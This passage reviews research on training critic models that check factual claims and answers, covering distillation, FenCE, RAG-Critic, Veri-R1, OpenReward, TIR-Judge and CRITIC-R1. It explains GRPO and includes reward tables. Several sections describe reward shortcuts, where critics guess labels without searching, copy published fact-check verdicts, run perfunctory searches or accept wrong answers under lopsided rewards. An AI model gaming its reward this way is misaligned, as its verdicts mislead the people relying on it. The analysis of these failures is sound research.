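Several ideas behind current training sets date from 2023. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write labels and trained a smaller critic, based on Llama 2 7B, to reproduce them, a method called distillation. They collected 19,317 labels on whether a passage is relevant, 11,181 on whether it supports the answer, 3,831 on how useful the answer is, and about 12,600 on whether a search would help. Because relevance and support had separate labels, the critic could mark a passage as on topic but not supporting the answer. The critic then labelled about 146,000 examples, which were used to train an answering model to judge its own output as it wrote.

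Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*, trained a critic to tell whether an answer failed because the search had returned a useless passage or because the answering model had failed to use a good one. The remedy is to search again in the first case and generate a new answer in the second. The critic had only 250 million parameters, and its training labels came from simple text matching. If the passage did not contain the right answer, the label was "retrieval error". If it did but the model's answer shared no words with the passage, the label was "generation error".

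On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this critic was 78% accurate, compared with 66% for ChatGPT. But the matching rules are crude and have no error label for a wrong answer that picks another name out of the right passage, which is a common and convincing mistake. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can mislabel examples, particularly when an answer depends on several sources.

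*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) adds records of tool use to the training examples for its reward model, Themis. Each example contains a thought about what to check, a call to a tool, the tool's result and a written rationale. The seven tools include a calculator, a translator and Google search. GPT-4 wrote the thoughts, calls and rationales, and people ran the tools. When a question came with only a right answer, Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 write a wrong one and told it to make the two indistinguishable. They then removed records with invalid formats, failed calls or more than three steps, which left about 13,600 for training.

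Themis chose the right answer from a pair 93.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a reward model trained on the same pairs without tools. It also relied on what the tools returned. Its accuracy fell only slightly when Li and colleagues altered a tool's result so that the right answer became the wrong one, for instance by changing New York's weather from sunny to raining.

Most of the improvement came from tools that give a definite answer. Accuracy on translation rose from 34% to 91%, but on the questions for Google search it fell from 72% to 65%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the mixed sources of those questions, some of which came from Reddit. When they trained a model on search questions alone, the search tool raised accuracy from 65% to 76%. Unlike a calculator's output, a search result still needs interpretation, so a model probably learns less from copying recorded searches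 than from copying recorded calculations.

### FenCE: adding critiques and documents to human labels

FenCE starts from eight public datasets in which people judged whether claims written by language models were factual. The claims come from news summaries, answers to questions and dialogues. Most of the datasets give each claim a yes/no label and one source document, usually a news article or a Wikipedia page. Xie and colleagues added two things to these datasets.

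To add critiques, they had a larger model, Llama-3-70B-chat, judge each claim up to ten times, explaining its reasoning before giving a verdict. If a verdict matched the human label, they kept it and its critique. If none matched, they discarded the example. This gave critiques for 77.2% of the examples.

Xie and colleagues added documents by having the same model write queries for Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. A ranking program selected the five passages closest to the claim. Llama-3-70B-chat then judged the claim against these passages, and the researchers kept the passages if the verdict matched the human label on the original document. They reasoned that a true claim, unlike an invented one, will usually have support elsewhere. The tools supplied new documents for 54.1% of the examples. For Boseman's birthday, they returned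 a short database entry, an encyclopaedia article and a long Wikipedia passage, so the critic saw the same fact in several forms.

A model that gets ten attempts at a yes/no question could match the human label by luck while giving a bad reason. Xie and colleagues checked samples by hand and found 43 of 45 critiques and 44 of 45 document sets accurate. Lucky matches therefore seem to have produced few bad examples, though the samples are small.

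They then trained Llama-3-8B-chat on the result and tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets that pair claims with documents and human labels. The table shows balanced accuracy for the whole collection and for WiCE, one of the ten datasets.

| Critic | LLM-AggreFact | WiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-chat, no further training | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| Trained on the human labels only | 71.8% | 64.6% |
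| With critiques added | 73.7% | 71.7% |
| With critiques and new documents (FenCE) | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-chat, which wrote the critiques | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 80.4% |

Together, the critiques and documents added 2.9 points over training on the human labels alone, less than the 5.4 points the labels had already added.

The gain is also uneven, at 11.4 points on WiCE and an average of only 1.9 on the other nine datasets. More than half of WiCE's claims are only partly supported by their documents. Xie and colleagues suspect that some of the training data labels such claims "factual", which would teach a critic to accept them. Llama-3-70B-chat could not produce a verdict that matched the label for many of these examples, so the filter removed them. If they are right, some of the benefit credited to critiques came from discarding bad labels. An ablation that applied the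 filter but left out the critiques would separate the two effects, but they did not report one.

Balanced accuracy combines both error rates, so these results do not show how much of the gain came from reducing false agreement. LLM-AggreFact also supplies the documents, so it tests how well FenCE uses the evidence it is given, but not how well it would do with pages it had found itself.

### Using FenCE to make answering models more factual

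Xie and colleagues also used FenCE to build training data for answering models. Using prompts from FActScore, the answering model wrote five short biographies of each of 400 people. A language model split the biographies into claims, the three tools fetched documents, and FenCE judged every claim.

Xie and colleagues asked the answering model whether each rejected claim was factual, without showing it any documents. If it replied "unknown", they had it delete the claim. If it gave a definite reply, they had it correct the claim using FenCE's critique. This rule was meant to keep little-known facts out of the training data. Earlier research had found that training a model to state facts it barely learned can make it produce more false claims, because the training teaches it to make claims beyond what it has learned.

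FenCE then scored the original and revised biographies by their share of factual claims. The answering model trained first on the best ones and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better output in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

In biographies of 100 new people, the share of claims that were correct rose from 38.6% to 55.4% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 51.0% to 65.4% for Llama-3-8B-chat. The Llama 3 model's biographies averaged 20.4 correct facts, up from 17.8, and 10.8 errors, down from 17.2, so it did not improve just by writing less. It wrote more about famous people and less about obscure ones, whom it also declined to write about more often.

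Only part of the gain is due to FenCE. The best earlier method, which preferred the higher-scoring biography, reached 58.5% with the untrained Llama-3-8B-chat as its critic and 60.9% with FenCE. Adding corrections raised this to 64.4%, and deleting unknown facts instead of correcting them added about one more point, for 65.4%. The test used evidence from the same three tools as the training, so it might not detect errors that come from those sources.

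### RAG-Critic: learning from a catalogue of real errors

RAG-Critic judges answers that a model wrote after reading retrieved passages. Dong and colleagues started with nine datasets, including questions, dialogues and claims to verify, and retrieved Wikipedia passages for each item. Fifteen open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters wrote answers, so that the errors would not all be typical of one model. Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with the reference answer and explained what was wrong with the bad ones.

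Qwen2.5-72B then labelled each explanation in its own words, which produced over 20,000 different labels. Removing rare and badly formed ones left about 4,000. A clustering program grouped these by meaning, GPT-4o named the groups, and three doctoral students sorted them under broader headings. The resulting hierarchy has seven broad types, 19 narrower ones and more than 4,000 specific labels. For example, "inaccurate response" is a broad type, "entity and concept confusion" is a narrower one, and "passage misinterpretation" is a specific label.

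The critic is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its supervised training data contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with their questions and passages. It learned to write a verdict and, for wrong answers, labels from all three levels. Its input did not include the reference answer, since none would be available when the critic is used.

Dong and colleagues then trained the critic with a round of DPO that they call coarse-to-fine. They paired each correct judgement with unsuitable judgements from two pools. Some were judgements of right answers, so the critic learned to prefer "error" to "correct" when an answer was wrong. Others were judgements of different wrong answers, so it also learned to prefer error labels that fit the answer at hand to labels that fit another.

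Dong and colleagues tested the critic on 1,900 answers, half of them wrong. Their results convert to these error rates:

| Critic | False agreement rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Critic (3B) | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 22.1% |
| o1-preview | 40.6% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 1.3% |

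The untrained models differ widely in how readily they accept an answer, and model size does not explain the differences. RAG-Critic has by far the lowest false agreement rate, without a higher rate of false rejections.

The test favoured the small model, however, because the answers came from the same nine datasets and model families as its training data, and Qwen2.5-72B had labelled both sets in the same way. Dong and colleagues also removed doubtful cases by keeping a test item only if GPT-4o and a human checker both agreed with its label. The small model beat GPT-4o by 18 points without access to the correct answers, but it may have learned patterns specific to this material. Results on unfamiliar datasets with independent labels would show how much of its advantage is general.

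In the full system, a planning model uses the critic's labels to choose a remedy, such as rewriting the query or summarising a passage. Across seven datasets, this raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 28.7 to 34.0 and the scores of three other models by 2.8 to 3.8 points. Each dataset contributed only 100 questions. On the three datasets where Dong and colleagues tried removing the critic, scores fell by 3.6 to 5.0 points. Removing the automatic planning lowered scores by 2.8 to 5.7 points, so the two parts mattered about equally.

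### Inheriting the teacher's false agreements

A critic trained on another model's labels also learns that model's mistakes, though scattered mistakes do little harm. Suppose a teacher model wrongly accepts 60 of 300 wrong answers. If those 60 are spread at random, the critic sees similar answers rejected four times out of five and learns to reject them. If all 60 repeat one misconception, every example of it is labeled "correct", and the critic learns to accept it. The shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured suggest that many mistakes are systematic.

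*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) derives a version of this for models that sort items into classes. Let *R*(*c*, *c′*) be the share of items of true class *c* that carry the label *c′*. A teacher trained on these noisy labels predicts correctly if, for every wrong class *c′*,

*R*(*c*, *c*) > *R*(*c*, *c′*) + a fixed margin.

A student trained on the teacher's top choice needs the same condition to hold, so it succeeds and fails where the teacher does. If the student learns from the teacher's two best guesses instead, it no longer needs the margin. That helps when there are many classes, but not for a critic that can only accept or reject, because it has just two.

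Inherited mistakes are hard to see in the usual tests. The Self-RAG critic agreed with GPT-4 on 93.5% of labels about support, but the test used GPT-4's labels as the correct answers, so every false agreement the critic copied from GPT-4 counted as a success. Asai and colleagues checked GPT-4's own labels on 20 examples of each type and agreed with 90% of those about support. With so few examples, the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

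Voting among several teacher models corrects isolated mistakes better than shared ones. On 100 of Med-V1's examples, a three-model vote matched the human consensus 74 times, compared with 73 for the best single model. The trained critics averaged about 73% on five biomedical test sets, up from 51% before training, while much larger models scored between 72% and 74%. The small critics therefore matched models like their teachers but did not surpass them. Jin and colleagues point out that errors in the test labels may also keep every model's score near that level. Ma and colleagues found that, for Search-Gen-V, even repeated votes by the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave less reliable labels than single verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

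A better safeguard is to give the teacher information that the critic will not have. Qwen2.5-72B could see the reference answers when it labelled RAG-Critic's data. Without them, it accepted a fifth of the wrong answers in the test. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses a strong model such as GPT-5 to criticise mathematical solutions and discards a solution's critiques if the model's verdict on the final answer disagrees with a rule-based checker.

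FenCE's human labels do the same job, and its critic scored 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the much larger teacher model that wrote its critiques. A critic can therefore avoid inheriting its teacher's errors if something more reliable than the teacher determines each verdict. However, the filter also removes useful examples. When Llama-3-70B-chat accepted a wrong claim ten times out of ten, the example was dropped from the training set, so FenCE never copied the mistake but also missed the correction it could have learned from. Keeping such examples with the human verdict and no critique would preserve that correction, along with any errors the human labellers had made.

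Seo and colleagues looked for such errors in 1,749 examples from 14 public test sets, most of them part of LLM-AggreFact. They rechecked the examples where language models had given good reasons for disagreeing with the human label, and found that 117 labels (6.7%) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. The true share of wrong labels may be higher, because they did not recheck examples on which the models and the original labellers agreed. Most corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported", so the labellers had mainly overlooked support that was there. A critic trained on such labels would learn false rejections from the human labels and, if a model wrote the other labels, false agreements from those.

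Correcting the test sets also changed the critics' ranking. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained on 14,000 human-made examples and 21,000 written by a Llama model, dropped from second to fifth among nine critics. It was weakest on claims that require combining several facts. Seo and colleagues improved a small critic on such claims by adding synthetic examples of them to its training data.

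Critics are now often trained on supervised examples before reinforcement learning. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter critic that checks whether answers quote a table correctly. When trained with reinforcement learning from the start, the critic produced malformed output, such as repeated verdict tags. Training it first on a stronger model's critiques fixed the format and taught it some of that model's ways of checking. Med-V1 also went through both stages, but nearly all of its improvement came from the supervised one, and reinforcement learning added less than one percentage point to its average accuracy. However, Med-V1 is given the article it needs, and a critic that has to find its own evidence has more to learn by trial and error.

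## Reinforcement learning for critics that search

A supervised critic learns from finished search records, each containing a series of queries, the pages they returned and the verdict that followed. In use, the critic's searches soon diverge from these records. It words a query differently, gets different pages, and has to handle results that weren't in its training data. Developers also tend to keep only the records that end in a correct verdict, so the critic sees few failed searches and gets little practice at recovering from one.

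In reinforcement learning, the critic runs its own searches during training and receives a reward based on how each attempt turns out. It can therefore find ways of searching that its teacher never used.

### Imitation compared with practice

*MM-VeriAgent* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of the two methods. Its critic decides whether a post with an image and text is genuine and, if not, whether the text is false, the image is fake or the two don't belong together. The critic can make up to three tool calls, choosing from nine tools that include web search, an image captioner and detectors of AI-generated images.

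The untrained model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, classified 34.3% of posts correctly without tools and only 26.0% with them. Training it to imitate records of GPT-5-mini's tool use on 8,000 posts raised its accuracy with tools to 59.6%. Adding records for another 2,000 posts raised accuracy to 59.8%, whereas using those 2,000 posts for reinforcement learning raised it to 70.4%. GPT-5-mini scored 57.1% with the same tools, which is close to the score of the critic trained only by imitation and 13 points below that of the critic trained with reinforcement learning.

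Practice may not explain the whole difference. The reward used the true labels, so if the records included some of GPT-5-mini's wrong verdicts, reinforcement learning also had better labels to learn from. The tools take their input directly from the post, so the critic learned which tool to call but not how to write a query. These fixed inputs let the researchers speed up training by running the tools in advance and replaying the stored results, which cut the time per post from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds. A critic that writes its own queries cannot rely on stored results, because each new wording may return different pages.

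Imitation is still a common first stage. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) made its training records more like real practice. A mid-sized model searched the web, and from the second step on, GPT-5.1 reviewed each step before it took effect. If the model tried to stop without enough evidence, GPT-5.1 revised the reasoning and made the model choose again. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the resulting 4,361 records, all with correct verdicts, before reinforcement learning. The final critic averaged 70.4% accuracy on six fact-checking test sets, the highest of the methods compared.

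### How GRPO trains a critic

All the critics in this section learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. DeepSeek's researchers introduced the method in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. For a critic that searches, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The critic receives a claim or an answer and makes several separate attempts to judge it. Because it samples its words at random, the attempts differ in their queries, the pages they find and sometimes their verdicts.
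2. A program gives each attempt a reward, *R*.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. Training makes the words of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely.

The comparison in the third step is the group-relative advantage. For attempt *i* in a group of *G*, it is

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean(*R₁*, …, *R_G*)) / std(*R₁*, …, *R_G*),

where std is the standard deviation. An attempt with an average reward has an advantage of zero. Older methods train a second model to predict how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the group's average.

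Two limits keep the updates small. If ρ is the new probability of a word divided by its old probability, training maximises the smaller of ρ*A* and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*, so moving ρ more than ε from 1 in the favoured direction brings no further gain. A separate penalty keeps the critic close to a reference model, usually the one it started from. Training also normally skips text returned by the search engine, since the critic did not write it.

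Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a query, the reasoning or the verdict. A good query in an attempt that ends badly therefore becomes less likely. Over many attempts these errors should average out, because good queries lead to good verdicts more often than bad queries do.

If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the critic learns nothing from that claim. Wang, Qiu and colleagues therefore dropped claims that their critic judged correctly three times out of three. Partial credit may also help, by making rewards differ within a group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for a model with 0.8 billion parameters that searches for answers to questions. A reward for exactly matching the right answer did worst in all three repetitions, even when performance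 was measured by exact matches. This could be because rewards varied too little within groups, though the study does not establish this.

### Veri-R1's reward for verdicts with evidence

Rewarding a critic only for correct verdicts can strengthen the habit of accepting claims without checking them. There are only a few possible verdicts, so a critic that does this will often be right and earn the reward. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) designs a reward to prevent this.

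Their critic checks a claim by searching a fixed collection of documents up to three times. It then gives a label ("support", "refute" or "not enough information") and lists the passages it relied on. The training data includes a list of the right passages for each claim, called the gold evidence. The reward is

*R* = *R*_label × *w*_validity + *R*_evidence + *R*_format.

- *R*_label is 2 if the label is right and 0 otherwise.
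- *w*_validity depends on the share of the gold evidence that the critic cites. It is 1 if the critic cites all of it, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. When the true label is "not enough information", the weight is always 1.
- *R*_evidence is the number of gold items cited, divided by the number of different items in the critic's list and the gold list combined. It is 1 for a perfect match and falls if the critic misses items or adds irrelevant ones.
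- *R*_format is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a claim is true and has two gold evidence items. With correctly formatted output, the rewards are:

| Label | Evidence cited | Label × validity | Evidence | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support (right) | None | 2 × 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Support (right) | One gold, one irrelevant | 2 × 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.33 |
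| Support (right) | Both gold, one irrelevant | 2 × 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Support (right) | Exactly both gold | 2 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Refute (wrong) | None | 0 × 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refute (wrong) | Exactly both gold | 0 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A critic that gives a label without evidence earns 1, whether the label is right or wrong. Credit for the label requires finding more than half of the gold items, so finding one of two earns nothing for the label either. A critic that finds both passages but misreads them earns 2, more than one that guesses the right label without evidence.

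An invented group of four attempts at this claim shows the effect on training more clearly. The table compares Veri-R1's reward with a simple reward of 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one.

| Attempt | Simple reward | Advantage | Veri-R1 reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refute, no evidence | 0 | −1.73 | 1 | −0.66 |
| Support, no evidence | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.66 |
| Support, one gold and one irrelevant | 1 | +0.58 | 1.33 | −0.40 |
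| Support, exactly both gold | 1 | +0.58 | 4 | +1.72 |

The simple reward raises the probability of the lucky agreement in the second row as much as that of the well-supported verdict in the last row. Veri-R1's reward makes the lucky agreement less likely, and the well-supported verdict is the only attempt it makes more likely.

The one exception is a claim whose true label is "not enough information", where the critic earns 3 for giving that label even if it cites nothing. If the three labels are equally common, a critic that cites no evidence would average (3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.67 by always giving this label, but only 1 by always answering "support". A critic that can't find evidence therefore scores better by saying so. This discourages false agreement, but it also offers some reward for not searching.

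### What Veri-R1's training improved

He and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, in three ways. The first method trained the models to imitate verification records that GPT-4o wrote. The other two used reinforcement learning, either "offline", with the evidence already in the prompt, or "online", with the model running its own searches.

They tested the critics on five sets of claims, two from the same sources as the training data and three from elsewhere. All the critics had to search during the test. The table gives averages over the five sets. Joint accuracy is the share of claims for which the critic gave both the right label and exactly the right evidence.

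| Training | Qwen: joint accuracy | Qwen: right label | Llama: joint accuracy | Llama: right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 54.4% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Supervised | 24.4% | 53.7% | 18.3% | 49.0% |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 59.5% | 21.2% | 50.5% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 40.4% | 63.8% | 34.4% | 62.6% |
| None, larger model (7B or 8B) | 26.6% | 59.6% | 27.0% | 59.5% |

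Online training gave the best average results for both models, and the trained models beat others more than twice their size. The trained Qwen critic had slightly higher joint accuracy than GPT-4o (38.0%), though GPT-4o chose the right label more often (68.5%).

The advantage of online over offline training suggests that practising the search itself matters. In one example, the critics checked the claim that an Olympic medal goes to successful competitors at the Games and that first place receives a medal for the highest achievement in a non-military field. The offline critic repeated one general query about the criteria for Olympic medals and concluded that there was not enough information. The online critic split the claim in two, searched for each part and correctly judged the claim to be supported.

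The comparison with supervised training is less convincing. Supervised training barely changed either model here, although it raised MM-VeriAgent's accuracy by more than 33 points. The supervised version of Veri-R1 trained only the weights added by LoRA, and a better supervised version might have narrowed the gap.

The largest gain in joint accuracy was 30 points, for Qwen on the FEVER dataset, from 19.0% to 49.1%. But the share of right labels rose by only 7 points, from 62.8% to 69.6%. The share of claims for which Qwen chose the right label and cited all the gold evidence, with extra items allowed, rose by 9 points, from 47.2% to 55.9%. Most of the 30-point gain therefore came from Qwen no longer citing unnecessary passages, which makes its verdicts easier for a person to check but not more accurate.

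HOVER is the only one of the five test sets with just two labels, "supported" and "not supported", so the false agreement rate can be read directly from its results. Qwen failed to reject 34% of the unsupported claims before online training and 35% after it. Llama's rate fell from 54% to 39%. False rejection fell by about three points for both models. Both also became much better at citing evidence, but false agreement fell only in Llama, which had started with more of it.

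On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, nearly all of Qwen's improvement came from recognising missing evidence. It correctly labelled 90% of the "not enough information" claims, up from 64%, while its results on the other two labels changed by no more than about three points. One would expect this change from a reward that favours "not enough information" when a search fails.

He and colleagues also report that larger models tend not to give this label, and attribute this to overconfidence. In their results, the untrained Qwen 7B recognised 10 to 26 percentage points fewer of these cases than the untrained Qwen 3B on the four sets that use the label. But the untrained Llama 8B recognised slightly more of them than the untrained Llama 3B on all four, so size alone doesn't explain the problem. The larger Qwen model also mislabelled many of these claims "refute", which leads to false rejection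 rather than false agreement.

### Testing the parts of the reward

He and colleagues also trained versions without some parts of the reward. Without the evidence reward, Qwen's choice of evidence improved for about 40 training steps and then got worse. Without the validity weight, both models less often gave the right label together with all the gold evidence. After about 60 steps, Qwen cited all the gold evidence much less often, and it recovered only partly. The researchers interpret this as a shortcut in which the critic verifies one part of a claim and guesses the rest.

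A second study supports rewarding more than the verdict. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained critics on real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. Their critic writes questions about the claim, searches for an answer to each and then gives a verdict. It earns rewards for a correct verdict and for questions and answers that resemble those written by human fact-checkers. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, accuracy fell by 3.6 to 7.4 points across four models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims with both a correct verdict and adequate evidence fell from 48.0% to 31.0%. The drop in accuracy is the stronger result, because the second drop is partly due to the test scoring evidence by word overlap with the human version, as the reward does.

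Rewards like these need human-made lists of evidence, and such lists contain mistakes. Veri-R1's training sources include the claim that the actress Jennifer Garner grew up in a city where two rivers meet. The listed evidence shows that two rivers meet in Charleston, West Virginia, but not that Garner grew up there. A critic rewarded for judging this claim supported would learn to accept claims after checking only part of them.

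To remove such cases, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o each claim with its evidence and kept the claim only if GPT-4o chose the right label and exactly the right passages. About 70% of the claims remained. This filter probably removed many bad labels, but also some claims that were merely difficult. It would also keep any mistake that GPT-4o and the human labellers share. In OpenFC, Wang, Qiu and colleagues instead kept claims that their critic got wrong at least once in three attempts, including 2,689 that it got wrong every time. The critic can learn the most from those claims, but they are also the most likely to have wrong labels.

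A critic trained on the open web could also earn its reward by finding a published verdict instead of the evidence, because fact-checking organisations have already judged many of the claims in these datasets. OpenFC's search tool therefore blocks fact-checking sites, along with pages that are undated or newer than the claim.

### OpenReward: crediting searches only when the verdict is right

Gold evidence lists are rare for long answers. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a critic for long answers without them. The critic compares two answers to a question, searches Wikipedia, arXiv (a collection of research papers) or PubMed, and picks the better answer. Its reward is

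*R* = *R*_verdict + sign(*R*_verdict) × λ × *R*_tool.

*R*_verdict is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, *R*_tool is 1 if the critic used a suitable tool, and λ is 0.5. The sign is 1 when *R*_verdict is positive and 0 otherwise. The total reward is therefore 1.5 for a right choice with a suitable tool, 1 for a right choice without one, and 0 for a wrong choice, even if the critic used a suitable tool.

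Hu and colleagues tried removing each safeguard. With a reward for the verdict alone, the critic guessed without searching and performed worse. When suitable searches earned credit regardless of the verdict, it searched too much. This follows from the advantage formula, because in a group where every verdict is wrong, the attempts that searched would have the highest rewards, and training would strengthen them despite their wrong verdicts.

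This reward is weaker than Veri-R1's in one respect, because it depends on whether the critic searched in a suitable place, not on whether the search found anything useful. A critic can run a perfunctory search, guess correctly and still earn 1.5. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes training a research assistant, acknowledges the same gap. Its reward requires at least two successful tool calls but cannot detect whether the answer depends on what they returned.

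An example that Hu and colleagues present as a success illustrates the difficulty. The question was how foreign influences shaped Romania's culture. The critic searched Wikipedia and found material on Slavic influences. It noted that this material fit one answer, then chose that answer mainly because it was more detailed. The critic might well have made the same choice without the search.

### How OpenReward makes its training pairs

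Hu and colleagues produced over 27,000 training pairs without human labels. A language model read a document from Wikipedia, a scientific paper or a medical source and wrote a question about it. The model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without, and the answer written with the document counted as the better one.

This method requires few resources and produces long answers with realistic errors. But an answer written without the document may still be right, and its wording may reveal that the document was missing. In one sample pair, the worse answer opens with a remark that the information provided does not discuss the topic and that the answer will rely on the model's own knowledge. A critic could learn to reject answers that contain such remarks without checking the facts.

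The results help separate the effects of the data from those of the search. All the test pairs in this table come from the same procedure as the training pairs. RM-R1 is an existing critic based on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as OpenReward.

| Critic | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no tools | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o with search, no training | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
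| RM-R1, no tools | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| RM-R1 after training on the same pairs, no tools | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenReward, with search | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

Training RM-R1 on the pairs without tools added 14 points. This can hardly have taught it many of the facts in the test questions, so it probably learned to recognise how the better answers are written. OpenReward scored another 23 points higher. Some of that difference probably comes from search, but the two critics also had different earlier training. Search without training added only about nine points for GPT-4o.

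Some of the strongest models did worse than guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the "better" medical answer only 33% of the time without tools. Perhaps it favored fluent answers with invented details, the kind of error that search should prevent. But many of the answers written without the document may also have been good, in which case the label reflects how an answer was made rather than how accurate it is. Human ratings of a sample of these pairs would help settle this.

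Most of OpenReward's lead disappeared on test sets made in other ways. On two general collections of human preferences, PandaLM and RewardBench, it averaged 78.5%, and the best rival, RRM-7B, averaged 78.1%. Its lead over RM-R1 shrank from 37 points to 8. Hu and colleagues fairly point out that OpenReward used far less training data than RRM-7B (27,000 examples against 420,000), and that the training data of some rivals, including RM-R1, overlaps with RewardBench. The 91% should not be taken as OpenReward's accuracy on long answers in general, but the small lead doesn't show that search is useless, because many general preference questions don't depend on facts that a search could find.

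### Learning to check by running code

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic called TIR-Judge to write and run short programs while it compares answers. One task asked for a letter entirely in capitals that used the letter O at least 40 times. An untrained Qwen3-8B counted 23 in the first answer and 20 in the second, yet preferred the second for having more. TIR-Judge ran a program that counted 58 and 60 and found lower-case letters in the second answer, so it chose the first.

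Before training, access to code barely improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy. On a collection of reasoning and instruction-following tests, the model chose the better of two answers 65.5% of the time without code and 65.7% with it. After reinforcement learning, it scored 75.7%. This version was trained without a teacher model, alternating between reinforcement learning and supervised training on its own best attempts. It did about as well overall as a version that first imitated Gemini 2.5 Flash.

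In training, TIR-Judge gets full credit only if its verdict is right, its code runs without errors and its output has the right format. For safety and general conversation, it must also not run any code, which teaches it to reserve code for questions that code can settle. Running code does not supply missing facts. On the factual part of the RewardBench 2 test, TIR-Judge scored 64.8%, compared with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4, although it scored higher than Claude in mathematics.

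### CRITIC-R1 and over-aggressive criticism

Reinforcement learning can also increase false agreement if the reward favours it. *CRITIC-R1* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to solve the opposite problem, a critic that objects too often. Its critic has 3 billion parameters and reviews the work of a larger model that has searched for an answer. The critic reads the retrieved passages, the reasoning and the answer, but does not search. It gives a verdict of "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure", and if it finds a fault, it also states where the error is, what caused it and how to fix it. The answering model then tries again, using the critique as a hint.

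If the critic objects to a correct answer, the answering model may replace it with a wrong one on its second attempt. An untrained critic lowered the answering model's accuracy from 48.6% to 46.8% on HotpotQA and from 51.6% to 48.4% on Natural Questions (NQ).

CRITIC-R1's training uses two rewards in turn. The first, Conservative Judgement Alignment, covers the verdict and format, and penalises empty or generic comments. The second, Diagnostic Quality Alignment, adds credit for a critique whose location, explanation and proposed fix match those of a stronger model that has seen the reference answer. The critic earns this credit only if its verdict is right, so a plausible explanation of a non-existent error earns nothing. The rewards for the verdict are:

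| Critic's verdict | Reward if the answer is right | Reward if the answer is wrong | Reward if the true state is "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| "Incorrect" | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| "Unsure" | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The critic's reward is −1.0 for rejecting a right answer but only −0.3 for accepting a wrong one. If the critic believes an answer is wrong with probability *p*, and we ignore the few cases whose true state is "unsure", the expected reward is 0.7(1 − *p*) − 0.3*p* = 0.7 − *p* for "correct" and −(1 − *p*) + 0.5*p* = 1.5*p* − 1 for "incorrect". The second is larger only when *p* is above 0.68, so a critic that is two-thirds sure an answer is wrong has a higher expected reward if it accepts the answer. "Unsure" is never the best choice, because its expected reward is −0.1, and even at *p* = 0.68 the other two verdicts have an expected reward of 0.02.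 The diagnostic credit in the second stage may shift this threshold, since it goes only to right verdicts.

After training, the critic gave the verdict "correct" more often and the other two verdicts less often, as expected from these figures. The table shows the answering model's accuracy with and without the trained critic, then the critic's error rates before and after training. The false agreement rate here is the share of wrong answers that the critic did not flag as errors.

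| Test set | Accuracy without critic | Accuracy with trained critic | False agreement, before → after | False rejection, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 51.6% | 57.5% | 68.9% → 82.4% | 10.9% → 5.9% |
| HotpotQA | 48.6% | 50.6% | 69.9% → 83.3% | 17.0% → 5.0% |
| TriviaQA | 75.0% | 76.3% | 68.2% → 83.8% | 9.2% → 2.7% |
| ASQA | 48.7% | 51.6% | 63.4% → 79.7% | 11.9% → 4.5% |
| PopQA | 66.1% | 69.2% | 64.2% → 82.2% | 15.5% → 4.7% |
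| Average | 58.0% | 61.0% | 66.9% → 82.3% | 12.9% → 4.6% |

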